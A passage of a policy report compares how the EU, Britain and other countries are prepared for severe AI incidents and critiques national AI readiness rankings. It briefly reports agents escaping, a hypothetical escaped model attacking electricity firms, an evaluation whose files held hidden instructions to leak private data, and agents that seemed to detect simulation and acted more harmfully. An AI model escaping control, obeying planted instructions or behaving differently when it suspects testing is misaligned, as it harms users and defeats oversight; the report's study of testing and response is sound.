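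### Is the contrast as sharp as it looks?

The EU has more law and Britain has more technical capacity, a contrast that describes prevention and detection fairly well but response and recovery poorly.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Binding duties for models with systemic risk | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Detection | Power to demand information and access; 38 AI safety staff | Access by consent; more than 100 technical staff |
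| Response | National governments lead and EU bodies coordinate | One government with broad temporary powers |
| Recovery | Commission can order a developer to correct faults; member states restore services | Government departments restore services; no special duties for AI developers |

The testing of Anthropic's Mythos model shows most clearly how British and EU powers differ. The British institute tested the model in April 2026, when neither it nor the EU could have compelled Anthropic to provide access. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access, and it has used its powers to ask companies about failures they might prefer not to disclose. Britain has no comparable way to find out how many times a company's agents have escaped.

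Britain's strength in testing is also unusual. Most of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference studied were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation.

The EU's shortage of testing expertise may be easier to fix than Britain's lack of legal powers, since Britain cannot use the EU's. The EU can hire testers, pay contractors or use the British institute's published results. But hiring is slow when companies pay much more than governments do, and a legal right to examine a model is of little use if nobody on the staff knows what to look for.

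Britain has the advantage of a single chain of command in a crisis, but this comes from being one country and has little to do with its AI policy. France or Germany could also give orders quickly within its own borders, and the EU's difficulty arises when an incident spreads across member states.

### Models built in the United States or China

The EU bases its fines on worldwide turnover, so they are a real threat to foreign companies that want to sell in Europe. Non-European companies generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Act treats a model as on the market if people in the EU can download it, so it also applies to Chinese open-weight models.

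Enforcement would be much harder against a developer with little business in Europe. A Chinese laboratory that released its model for free download might ignore a fine, and a recall would not remove the copies already downloaded. Enforcement is easier against American companies, but the US government may retaliate. According to Soares, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences.

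Britain has a smaller market than the EU and relies more on cooperation. Companies may value the institute's tests because its staff find weaknesses before criminals do. The institute can also test open-weight models without permission once they are public, including Chinese models, even if their developers object. British officials have some authority over Google DeepMind's managers in London, but the company's American parent could move work elsewhere.

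Neither the EU nor Britain could stop a model running in an American or Chinese data centre. They could block network traffic, warn the owners of vulnerable systems and ask Washington or Beijing to act. The British institute is well placed to ask Washington, because it already tests models jointly with CAISI and belongs to an international network of similar bodies.

### What Europe lacks, according to CFG

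The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has proposed twenty policies to fill gaps in Europe's preparedness. CFG's *AI Preparedness* began with more than forty ideas. Its evaluators judged how urgent, politically realistic and difficult each one was, and how well it would work in five possible futures: AI progress slows, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race each other, governments cooperate after a serious incident, or AI takes over its own development.

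CFG rates six of the policies as very urgent:

1. Unify the EU's capital markets, so that AI companies can raise money more easily.
2. Hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay.
3. Build more computing capacity in special zones with faster permits. Europe has only 5% of the world's AI computing power.
4. Use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.
5. Fund research that makes models harder to misuse.
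6. Invest in the basic science of AI safety.

The first and third proposals would mainly improve adoption readiness and Europe's ability to build its own models. The other four directly concern preparedness, and the second would address the AI Office's shortage of technical staff. Less urgent proposals include a high-security data centre, a jointly run research institute modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and technology for checking whether countries keep to international AI agreements. CFG also wants the EU to work more closely with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India.

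None of the twenty policies is an emergency plan. CFG does not propose a lead authority for AI incidents, a procedure for disconnecting servers across borders, or regular exercises. This may be because its method favoured policies that were politically realistic and would be useful in all five futures. A plan for an escaped model would have little value if AI progress stalled, but could be essential if it continued.

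Many of the proposals also need both the Commission and national governments to act. CFG considers the unified capital market politically difficult because member states would have to harmonise deeply rooted financial rules. A cross-border shutdown procedure would involve policing and national security, which governments guard even more closely.

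## Other countries and the international network of institutes

Most governments have no frontier developer within their borders to inspect or restrain. They can still set conditions for foreign developers, test models already on the market and protect their own hospitals, banks and power companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU and Britain. At the end of July 2026, only 22% of the provisions it identified were binding, and ten of the twenty had no binding provision of their own.

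The study left out defence and national security law and counted only provisions aimed at general-purpose AI. A country that scores poorly may therefore still have police, cyber and emergency powers that it could use in a crisis.

### South Korea: binding duties for very few models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The EU's comparable duties had begun in August 2025, so South Korea was first only among individual countries.

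The strictest duties apply to "high-performance AI", whose operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Separate rules cover "high-impact AI", meaning systems used for sensitive purposes such as health care. One system could fall under both sets of rules, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

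South Korea counts a model as high-performance only if its training used at least 10^26 computing operations, it is state of the art, and it poses a sufficiently severe risk. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's. According to the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no Korean company had trained a model above 10^26 operations by July 2026, so for now South Korea's duties concern foreign developers.

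South Korea's government kept the duties despite calls to suspend them but promised flexible enforcement, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). Fines will not start until January 2027 and are small, up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) per violation, the news site AlgeriaTech reports. Until then, the science ministry can inspect companies, order corrections and suspend a service it considers a safety threat. A suspension would probably worry a large developer far more than the fine.

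The act is weaker on response. It has no channel for reporting serious incidents, although in July the government was consulting on a draft notice that might partly fill the gap. Under voluntary guidelines, financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident could spread through the financial system. These guidelines are broader than most reporting rules because they cover incidents that have not yet happened but might. But they would not apply to the electricity firms in the invented incident, or to the developer of the escaped model.

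### Japan, Singapore and India: guidance and testing

Japan passed a law to promote AI in 2025, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese provision aimed at general-purpose models. The government relies on guidance and on its power as a customer. Under a 2026 procurement guideline, ministries must check a generative AI system before releasing it for use and again after a major update to the model. Public bodies and their suppliers must also report incidents within the government. A company that does not sell to the state can avoid these checks.

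Japanese guidance may carry more weight than its legal status suggests. An expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", but this is one person's account, and foreign developers may not read such guidance the same way. Japan's AI Safety Institute can test models but cannot require developers to change them.

Singapore publishes AI tests that companies can use voluntarily. Its testing framework, AI Verify, covers AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a 2026 starter kit explains how to test applications built on language models. The government has also committed to testing frontier models itself. To prepare for responding to AI incidents, Singapore has done little more than recommend that companies report those above a severity threshold it has not yet defined. In 2024 it hosted the meeting at which Southeast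 Asian ministers endorsed a voluntary regional guide to AI governance.

India has a more practical arrangement for cyberattacks. Its computer emergency team, CERT-In, already required organisations to report certain incidents within six hours, and it now names attacks that use AI to exploit software flaws in its guidance. If the escaped model attacked Indian electricity firms, they would have six hours to report it to CERT-In. India also plans a national database where companies could report AI incidents without penalty, which it hopes will encourage them to report more.

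Much of the rest is advisory. India's 2025 guidelines call for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action, but its only binding instrument in the study concerns online platforms. India's safety institute has no enforcement powers and does not belong to the international network of institutes. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Hosting a summit can help officials make useful contacts abroad, but it does not give their engineers access to unreleased models.

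### Australia: a rich country without an AI crisis plan

Australia had 45 provisions on general-purpose AI in the study by Schwab and colleagues, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. Some are demanding, such as New South Wales's requirement that its agencies ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. But Australia's national AI plan, released in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents through its existing crisis framework and provides no separate plan for an AI emergency.

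Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that this is not enough. The existing framework assigns each kind of hazard to particular ministers and departments but has no entry for AI. Officials would probably treat an AI emergency as a cyber incident, which the framework defines as damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. That definition would not cover a chatbot that coached someone through making a biological weapon.

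Their argument is less convincing for the hypothetical attack on electricity firms, because a break-in is clearly a cyber incident and Australia has a plan for those. Even so, the cyber agencies might not know whom to call at the AI company or who could order a data centre to disconnect the model. Grundy and Sadler want the government to settle these questions in advance, hold exercises with AI companies and data centre operators, and extend the law on critical infrastructure to the main providers of AI computing.

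The proposal cites China's emergency plan as a model, but that plan also leaves officials to fit an AI emergency into an older category. The proposal's list of decisions and contacts is more useful, and Australia could add it to its cyber plan without creating a separate plan.

### The Gulf, Latin America and Africa

Countries in these regions differ widely in how much of their AI policy has taken effect. The table shows where they stood at the end of July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues.

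| Country | In place | Proposed or abandoned | Reporting of serious AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Central bank guidance; binding data rules in a Dubai financial zone; ethics principles | Further plans in strategy papers | No duty |
| Brazil | Binding rules in criminal, court and election law | General AI bill, in the legislature since 2023 | Courts must report within 72 hours |
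| Chile | No instrument on general-purpose AI | AI bill from 2024 | No duty |
| Kenya | National strategy and code of practice, neither binding | AI bill from 2026 | Strategy promises a channel |
| South Africa | No instrument on general-purpose AI | Draft policy, withdrawn in April 2026 | No duty |

The United Arab Emirates prepares for AI risks mainly through its financial supervisors. The central bank's guidance calls for outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not law, but a bank that ignored it could lose its licence. In June 2026 the country set up a federal AI authority with enforcement powers, which few AI bodies elsewhere have. But the researchers found no requirement to report serious AI incidents, so the authority might learn of them late.

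Brazil has more binding provisions on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction in the study except the EU. They cover topics such as synthetic material in election campaigns and courts' use of AI, but none requires frontier developers to test their models. Brazil's general AI bill would go further, as would Kenya's and Chile's. Kenya's would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Chile's is unlikely to pass because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

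Kenya, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place some of the strictest duties on developers outside the EU, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. These four countries would score highly on an index that gave credit for bills, although none of the bills would help in an emergency today.

### What a state can do without a frontier developer

South Korea makes safety a condition of entering its market. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, advises companies to check that they comply before they launch a product.

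Researchers disagree about how far such rules change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller safety documents only for the strictest markets, which costs little and doesn't benefit customers elsewhere. The opposing view is that the EU's Code of Practice also covers testing and safeguards built into the model, and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive. Each view could be right about different rules. A small country is likely to benefit from the EU's demands when they change the model, but not when they only produce a report for EU regulators.

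Governments can also use their purchasing power, as Japan does, or ask developers for access. Voluntary agreements give Britain early access to models, but a country with fewer testers has less to offer in return. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the main frontier developers have not signed it. Fear of losing access may also discourage governments from making demands. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) observes that middle powers have become less willing to regulate strictly as they worry about their access to frontier technology, and that many developing countries depend on the United States or China for that access.

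A government can protect infrastructure without any AI developer's consent. It can require electricity firms to keep offline backups and hospitals to plan for the loss of an AI supplier, regardless of which model causes the disruption. Financial regulation is a good starting point, because some regulators already require firms to look for common causes behind separate incidents and decide how much disruption they could tolerate. Schwab and colleagues found neither requirement in any of the AI instruments they studied. For a poor country, protecting infrastructure may be a better use of scarce money than a testing laboratory, because it also protects against ordinary hackers and power failures.

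Countries can also pool their efforts. The EU is the only regional group in the study with binding rules for frontier developers. A country outside the EU could record incidents using the EU's categories and report them to the AI Office, which can demand changes from a developer. That country would then depend on the EU to decide which incidents mattered. China's World AI Cooperation Organization could offer another place to pool expertise.

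### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in late 2025, when it focused on the science of testing, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

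The members have published three joint tests:

| Date | Subject | Leading institutes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot test | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |

The third test shows how hard it is to compare results across languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and data leaks. The institutes tested two models on 156 tasks in English and on translations of those tasks into eight other languages. Some tasks asked an agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger.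 The agents used simulated tools, so nothing they did affected real systems.

Human reviewers then read what each agent had done and marked it as a pass or a fail. The larger, closed-weight model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. English results were slightly better overall, but not for both models or every kind of task.

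These percentages are too rough to support a ranking of languages. They combine safety with competence, since an agent could fail a harmless task by leaking a password, but also by refusing the task or using a tool incorrectly. Translation made this worse, because a tool might stop working if translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

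The institutes also had two other models judge the agents. These judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually more lenient than the reviewers, and disagreed with them most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated judges make large tests affordable, but a country that relied on them to check a model in Kiswahili could miss many failures that a Kenyan reviewer would notice.

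South Korea's institute found that varying temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had no significant effect on safety. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, with one exception that the institute could not explain. In a few English tasks, agents appeared to detect that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more likely to do something harmful.

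In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good testing practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose suitable tests, record the settings and scoring rules, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. If members follow it, they should find it easier to tell whether two results differ because of the models or the tests.

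### Who is missing, and who runs the tests

The network has no member from China, India, Latin America or the Gulf, and Kenya is its only African member. China's absence is the most serious for safety, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. India's absence has directly affected the tests. The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute to help, and both were among the languages in which the automated judges did worst.

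The United States is a member of the network but did not take part in the third exercise. NIST (2026), the parent body of the American testing centre, said in February that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for rigorous measurement. That is normal for a government agency, but other members should not assume they will get American help whenever they need it.

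Members also have very different amounts of control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each member did in the three exercises. The leading institutes ran the models and designed the tools for analysing the results. In the third exercise, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran their own tests. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, translated material and reviewed answers in Kiswahili, but the paper found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

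Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running a model, so money does not fully explain the division. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or lacked the means to do more. Either way, a country that has only written questions and marked answers may not be able to repeat the test when a new model appears. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise.

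No later joint exercise had been found by November 2026. The most recent known shared results are therefore for models from mid-2025, which were far less capable than today's.

### How far a small state can borrow preparedness

Prevention is the task for which a country can most easily rely on others. If British testers find a weakness in a model and the developer fixes it, every country that uses the model benefits. A small state pays nothing for this, but it has no say in which dangers the testers look for. The joint tests covered phishing and impersonation, which Kenya wanted tested, only because Kenyan researchers wrote those tasks themselves.

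Countries can only partly rely on others to detect dangers from AI. A government can learn from published results that a model is good at hacking, but not that the model is inside its own power network. The results may also arrive too late, especially if an institute saw an unreleased model under an agreement that limits what it can share. Some local testing takes little computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips for a study of speech recognition, according to Adan and colleagues. Testing whether a frontier model can attack a company network takes more computing power and rarer skills, so a small state would do better to use other countries' results for that and concentrate on its own languages and systems.

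Countries find it much harder to rely on others for incident response. If the escaped model attacked electricity firms in Kenya, Kenyan officials could ask British or American testers through the network what the model could do and how to recognise it. But they would still need their own engineers and emergency powers and, if the model were running in another country, help from that country's government.

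The network is poorly suited to obtaining that help. Of the safety institutes that Schwab and colleagues examined, only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. A Kenyan tester might quickly reach a colleague abroad who understood the model, but that colleague could not order a data centre to disconnect it. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving safety institutes formal crisis duties that begin under conditions agreed in advance. They also want direct lines between experts and governments, similar to Cold War hotlines. The World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries found clear gaps in emergency response and in joint exercises across borders.

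A small state could start with a list of people to call in the countries that host the most AI computing, and a short agreement with each government on what information a request must contain. After an attack, it would still have to restore its own power supply from backups made beforehand.

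## How the main country rankings are built and what they say

Several organisations combine national data on subjects such as laws, research and infrastructure into one score per country and publish the results as a ranking. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Oxford Insights, a British consulting firm, mainly measure how ready countries are to adopt AI. Other publishers compare how countries govern AI, and a research team in Beijing has ranked countries specifically on AI safety.

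### From raw data to a single score

Building an index begins with choosing indicators. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, which covers 174 economies, combines measurements, such as the number of broadband subscriptions, with opinion surveys on topics such as how well a country's laws adapt to digital business. For other indexes, compilers read national laws and strategies and award points for them.

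Few countries publish figures for every indicator, so the compilers must decide how to handle gaps. The IMF uses the latest available figure. A country with less than a quarter of the figures for any one part of the index gets no overall score. Under this rule, the IMF removed the scores of nine economies in December 2024, including Taiwan, a centre of AI chip-making. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, instead estimated missing values from a country's earlier results and from indicators that tend to rise and fall together. Estimating keeps a country in the ranking, but the estimates may be wrong.

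The next step is to put all the indicators on one scale, because subscriptions per 100 people cannot be added to a percentage of national income. Most compilers use the min-max formula, which gives the weakest country 0 and the strongest 1. If the share of people who use the internet ranges from 20% to 100% across the countries in an index, a country with 84% scores (84 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 0.8. For indicators where a low figure is better, such as the cost of internet access, the compilers reverse the scale. The scores are always relative to the other countries, so a country that scores 1 may still be poorly prepared.

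Finally, the compilers choose weights and combine the rescaled values, usually with a weighted mean:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here each s is a rescaled value and each w is its weight. A country that scores 0.8 for internet access and 0.4 for law would get 0.6 if the two had equal weight. If law counted three times as much, the country would get (0.8 + 3 × 0.4) ÷ 4, or 0.5.

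Indicators can have unequal weights even when every step is a simple average. The IMF averages four dimensions, so each accounts for a quarter of the total. But its table of indicators has ten entries under digital infrastructure and only two under regulation and ethics. If entries are weighted equally within each dimension, the number of fixed telephone lines accounts for a fortieth of a country's score, while the opinion survey about digital business law accounts for an eighth.

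### The IMF's index of adoption readiness

The IMF designed its index to measure how easily an economy could adopt AI, and says the index does not measure leadership in inventing AI. Its four dimensions are digital infrastructure; people's skills and the labour market; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics. Some of the indicators are only indirectly connected with AI. For example, the index includes postal reliability because online shopping depends on deliveries, and because good logistics need digital technology and skilled workers.

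Singapore came first with a score of 0.80 when the IMF released the results in June 2024. Denmark followed with 0.78 and the United States with 0.77, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. China was 31st and India 72nd. All the scores are for 2023. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) gives more exact figures from the IMF's data service: 0.771 for the United States, 0.698 for France and 0.635 for China.

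China builds the second-largest number of notable AI models, but it ranks lower than this would suggest because of how the ranking is designed. The only entry that covers AI-related research and patents is one of six under innovation and economic integration, so it accounts for about 4% of the total. Tariffs, other trade barriers, and the free movement of capital and people make up half of that dimension. A country can therefore lose more points by restricting trade and investment than it gains by leading the world in AI research.

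The scores also reflect long-term economic development. In the World Bank paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) tested 67 historical, political and economic factors to see which best predicted a country's score. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were associated with higher scores in 2023, and a history of revolutions and coups with lower scores. Mandon also compared each country's score with the score predicted from its exports and research. By that measure, China did better than expected for an upper-middle-income country.

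Few of the index's indicators relate to severe harm. In the hypothetical incident, where an escaped model attacks electricity firms, the indicators for secure internet servers and government effectiveness would be somewhat relevant. No indicator covers emergency powers, model testing or incident reporting, and the IMF does not present the index as a guide to these things. Because many of the indicators are opinions, the IMF advises readers to use the index to find areas to improve and not to rank countries, though many readers still use it for ranking.

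### Oxford Insights' index and its Resilience pillar

Oxford Insights has published eight editions of its Government AI Readiness Index. The earlier ones measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), has a broader aim, which is to measure how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". It covers 195 governments and has 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars:

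- **Policy capacity:** a national AI policy, the resources to carry it out, and international cooperation.
- **Governance:** principles and rules that protect people's rights and the interests of society.
- **AI infrastructure:** computing power, networks and usable data.
- **Public sector adoption:** testing and using AI in government, and delivering services online.
- **Development and diffusion:** the AI industry, research and skilled workers.
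- **Resilience:** managing the social, economic and environmental problems that widespread AI use brings, including monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security.

The resilience pillar is new in this edition. Iida and colleagues reasoned that AI will cause larger and more serious problems as it becomes more capable and more widely used, and that a government ready for AI must be able to deal with them. That ability comes close to preparedness, but the pillar also covers energy use, lost jobs and other effects of ordinary adoption, so a country could score well without any plan for an escaped AI model.

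The table gives the pillar scores, out of 100, for eight countries.

| Country | Rank | Policy capacity | Governance | AI infrastructure | Public sector adoption | Development and diffusion | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| France | 2 | 77.5 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 97.2 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 83.3 |
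| South Korea | 5 | 96.0 | 90.7 | 68.2 | 79.2 | 65.9 | 82.7 |
| China | 8 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 78.4 | 49.0 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 97.3 | 57.3 | 43.2 |
| Estonia | 21 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 99.6 | 46.0 | 64.4 |
| Kenya | 68 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 39.2 | 62.1 | 35.5 | 70.7 |

The United States leads overall because of its infrastructure and AI industry. On Resilience alone, it would rank ninth, and Denmark, 11th overall, would rank first with a score of 90.0. Kenya scores far higher on Resilience than the United Arab Emirates, although it is 49 places lower in the overall ranking. A reader interested in AI risk would therefore learn more from the Resilience scores than from the overall ranking, even though those scores also cover much that has little to do with severe harm.

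China rose from 23rd place in 2024 to eighth, and Iida and colleagues think its true position is probably higher. The Chinese government discloses little about its AI projects, outsiders cannot easily see where it uses AI, and much of China's technology runs on domestic platforms and standards. China's weakest pillar is public sector adoption, where it scores below Rwanda. That score is hard to believe, because Chinese local governments were rushing to adopt the AI agent OpenClaw within weeks of the index's publication, and it probably reflects what researchers could see from abroad.

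In scoring governance, Iida and colleagues give credit for voluntary programmes as well as legislation, because they accept that governments can reach similar goals by different routes. This helps explain how the United States scores 82.5 for governance without a federal statute on frontier AI.

The six pillars do not seem to carry equal weight. Australia ranks ninth, but a plain average of the published scores would put it above Germany (sixth), Singapore (seventh) and China (eighth).

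Oxford Insights released the results in December 2025 with errors in the scores and ranks, and published a corrected version in January 2026. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the original ranks, with China sixth, South Korea eighth and the Philippines 49th. The corrected version has China eighth, South Korea fifth and the Philippines 43rd. News reports with the old figures are still online, so anyone who quotes a rank from this edition should check which version it came from.

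Like many compilers, Oxford Insights takes part of its data from other indices. *Data Critique*, a page from a University of California, Los Angeles project, lists the 2024 edition's sources, which include the World Economic Forum's opinion survey and United Nations measurements of telecommunications. The IMF also uses data from both organisations, so shared data may partly explain any agreement between the two rankings.

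### The AGILE Index

The AI Governance International Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, comes from a group of research institutes in Beijing, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The AI scientist Yi Zeng leads the team. The 2025 edition covers 40 countries, up from 14 the year before, and uses 43 indicators grouped into 17 dimensions and four pillars.

The index follows the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", so its first pillar measures how developed a country's AI research, infrastructure and industry are. The second covers the environment for governing AI, including how many AI incidents the country has had. The third covers governance instruments such as strategies and laws, and the fourth covers how effective that governance is.

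This design combines preparedness with exposure, which sometimes work against each other. A large AI industry raises a country's score on the first pillar, although it also gives the country more to prepare for. Lower-income countries average 72 points on the second pillar, against 71 for rich ones, partly because they face fewer AI risks. The subjects that Zeng and colleagues examine under effectiveness include public trust in AI, the number of women in AI research, and how many models and datasets a country makes openly available. Releasing an open-weight model could therefore raise a country's score even if the model proved dangerous.

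Countries' scores vary most on two pillars, development (9.2 to 94.2) and governance instruments (10.7 to 99.9), so these probably affect the ranking most. Zeng and colleagues place countries with more than 60 points in a top tier, which includes China, the United States and Germany. The next tier, between 50 and 60 points, includes the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden.

China and the United States swapped the top two places in the 2025 edition, putting China first. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, for example the repeal of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report large training runs. The repeal removed a source of early warning, so there is a case for lowering the American score. But it did not improve China's ability to detect or contain a dangerous model, so China's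 rise to first place is not evidence that China is better prepared than before.

A Chinese science ministry programme and the Beijing city government funded the index, which is a reason for caution about its ranking China first. However, Chinese publishers do not always put China first. In July 2026, a research centre in Shanghai released another governance index at the World AI Conference that ranked the United States first and China second, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The Beijing team's own safety ranking, from February 2025, also puts the United States first.

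### Rankings based on human rights and OECD principles

The Global Index on Responsible AI focuses on the protection of human rights. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African organisation, released the index's second edition in July 2026. More than 150 researchers gathered and checked evidence from around the world, and the center says the results draw on over 100,000 data points. Such a network can find local rules and practices that a small team working in one language would miss.

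The second edition compares 135 countries. Its main finding is that laws, strategies and international commitments are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to make them work, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The centre also found that governments invest in AI skills while neglecting workers' rights, and often fail to prevent harmful uses such as surveillance. The gap between law and enforcement also matters for preparedness, because requiring reports achieves little if no official reads them.

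An individual country's place in this index is less relevant to its preparedness for advanced AI risks. Nigeria, for example, ranked 38th, the highest in Africa. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* attributes this to the country's work on AI literacy and children's rights online. This work is worthwhile, but it wouldn't help Nigerian officials find an escaped model or restore a power supply.

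The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, published its own index in February 2026. The OECD (2026) says the index measures national AI capabilities and tracks how governments are carrying out its Recommendation on AI, a set of agreed principles. The index concentrates on the OECD's five policy recommendations to governments, each with a component score between 0 and 1. Tran compared the American and French scores for 2024 with the median for the 38 countries in the published table.

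| Component | United States | France | Median of 38 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.345 |
| Infrastructure | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Jobs and skills | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Policy environment | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| International cooperation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The United States scores higher than France on policy environment, even though the EU's AI Act applies in France and the United States has no comparable federal law. This component evidently does not measure how strict a country's safety rules are. The OECD's principles are largely about building a healthy national AI sector that people can trust, and a country could follow them closely without preparing for a severe incident. The table omits China, so the index cannot be used to compare it with the United States, which is the most common comparison.

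### The Global Index for AI Safety

Of these rankings, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) focuses most directly on preparedness. The Beijing team behind the AGILE Index published it on 7 February 2025 as an assessment of countries' capabilities and preparedness for AI safety challenges. It also covers 40 countries and has 12 dimensions in six pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers | Source |
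|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; AI safety incidents | Index from the UN's telecommunications agency; the OECD's AI incident monitor |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks and laboratories | The team's search of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws related to AI safety; technical and policy frameworks | The team's search of public information |
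| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety | A database of computer science papers; the World Intellectual Property Organization |
| International participation | Involvement by government, industry, academia and civil society | A count of ten declarations, commitments and meetings |
| Existential safety | Planning by government and industry for risks to human survival | The team's assessment of governments; the Future of Life Institute's company grades |

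The United States came first with 76.0 points out of 100, just ahead of the United Kingdom and China.

| Score | Countries |
|---|---|
| Over 70 | United States 76.0, United Kingdom 74.6, China 72.7, South Korea 70.3 |
| 60 to 70 | Japan 66.6, Singapore 65.1, Canada 60.1 |
| 40 to 60 | France 54.5, Germany 49.4, Australia 49.3, Saudi Arabia 43.9, Netherlands 40.2 |
| 25 to 28 | Argentina 27.9, Italy 27.7, India 27.5, Russia 27.4, Switzerland 26.9, Türkiye 26.8, United Arab Emirates 26.4, Brazil 26.0, New Zealand 25.9, Malaysia 25.8, Israel 25.0 |
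| 20 to 25 | South Africa 24.9, Spain 24.3, Indonesia 23.9, Thailand 22.9, Norway 22.8, Ireland 22.4, Chile 22.1, Sweden 21.9, Portugal 21.2, Mexico 21.1, Finland 20.0 |
| Under 20 | Colombia 19.6, Poland 19.5, Denmark 19.1, Hungary 19.0, Belgium 17.1, Peru 15.8 |

No country scored between 28 and 40. The 12.3-point gap between the Netherlands (12th) and Argentina (13th) is slightly larger than the gap between Argentina and Peru, which came last. The index therefore separates a leading group from the rest, but it gives little reason to think that Italy is better prepared than Switzerland or Brazil.

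Safety institutes and published laws and frameworks seem to explain most of the order near the top. The team found specialised safety institutes in nine countries, including the eight highest-ranked. It listed none for Germany, Australia and Saudi Arabia, which come next, but credited each with both a law and a technical or policy framework.

Argentina is the ninth country with an institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. For this unit, the index cites a government notice about tools against cybercrime. Using AI to fight crime is different from testing advanced models. Argentina had no law or framework on the team's list and had taken part in none of the ten international activities, so the unit probably accounts for much of its lead over the countries below it.

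#### What counted as a safety law

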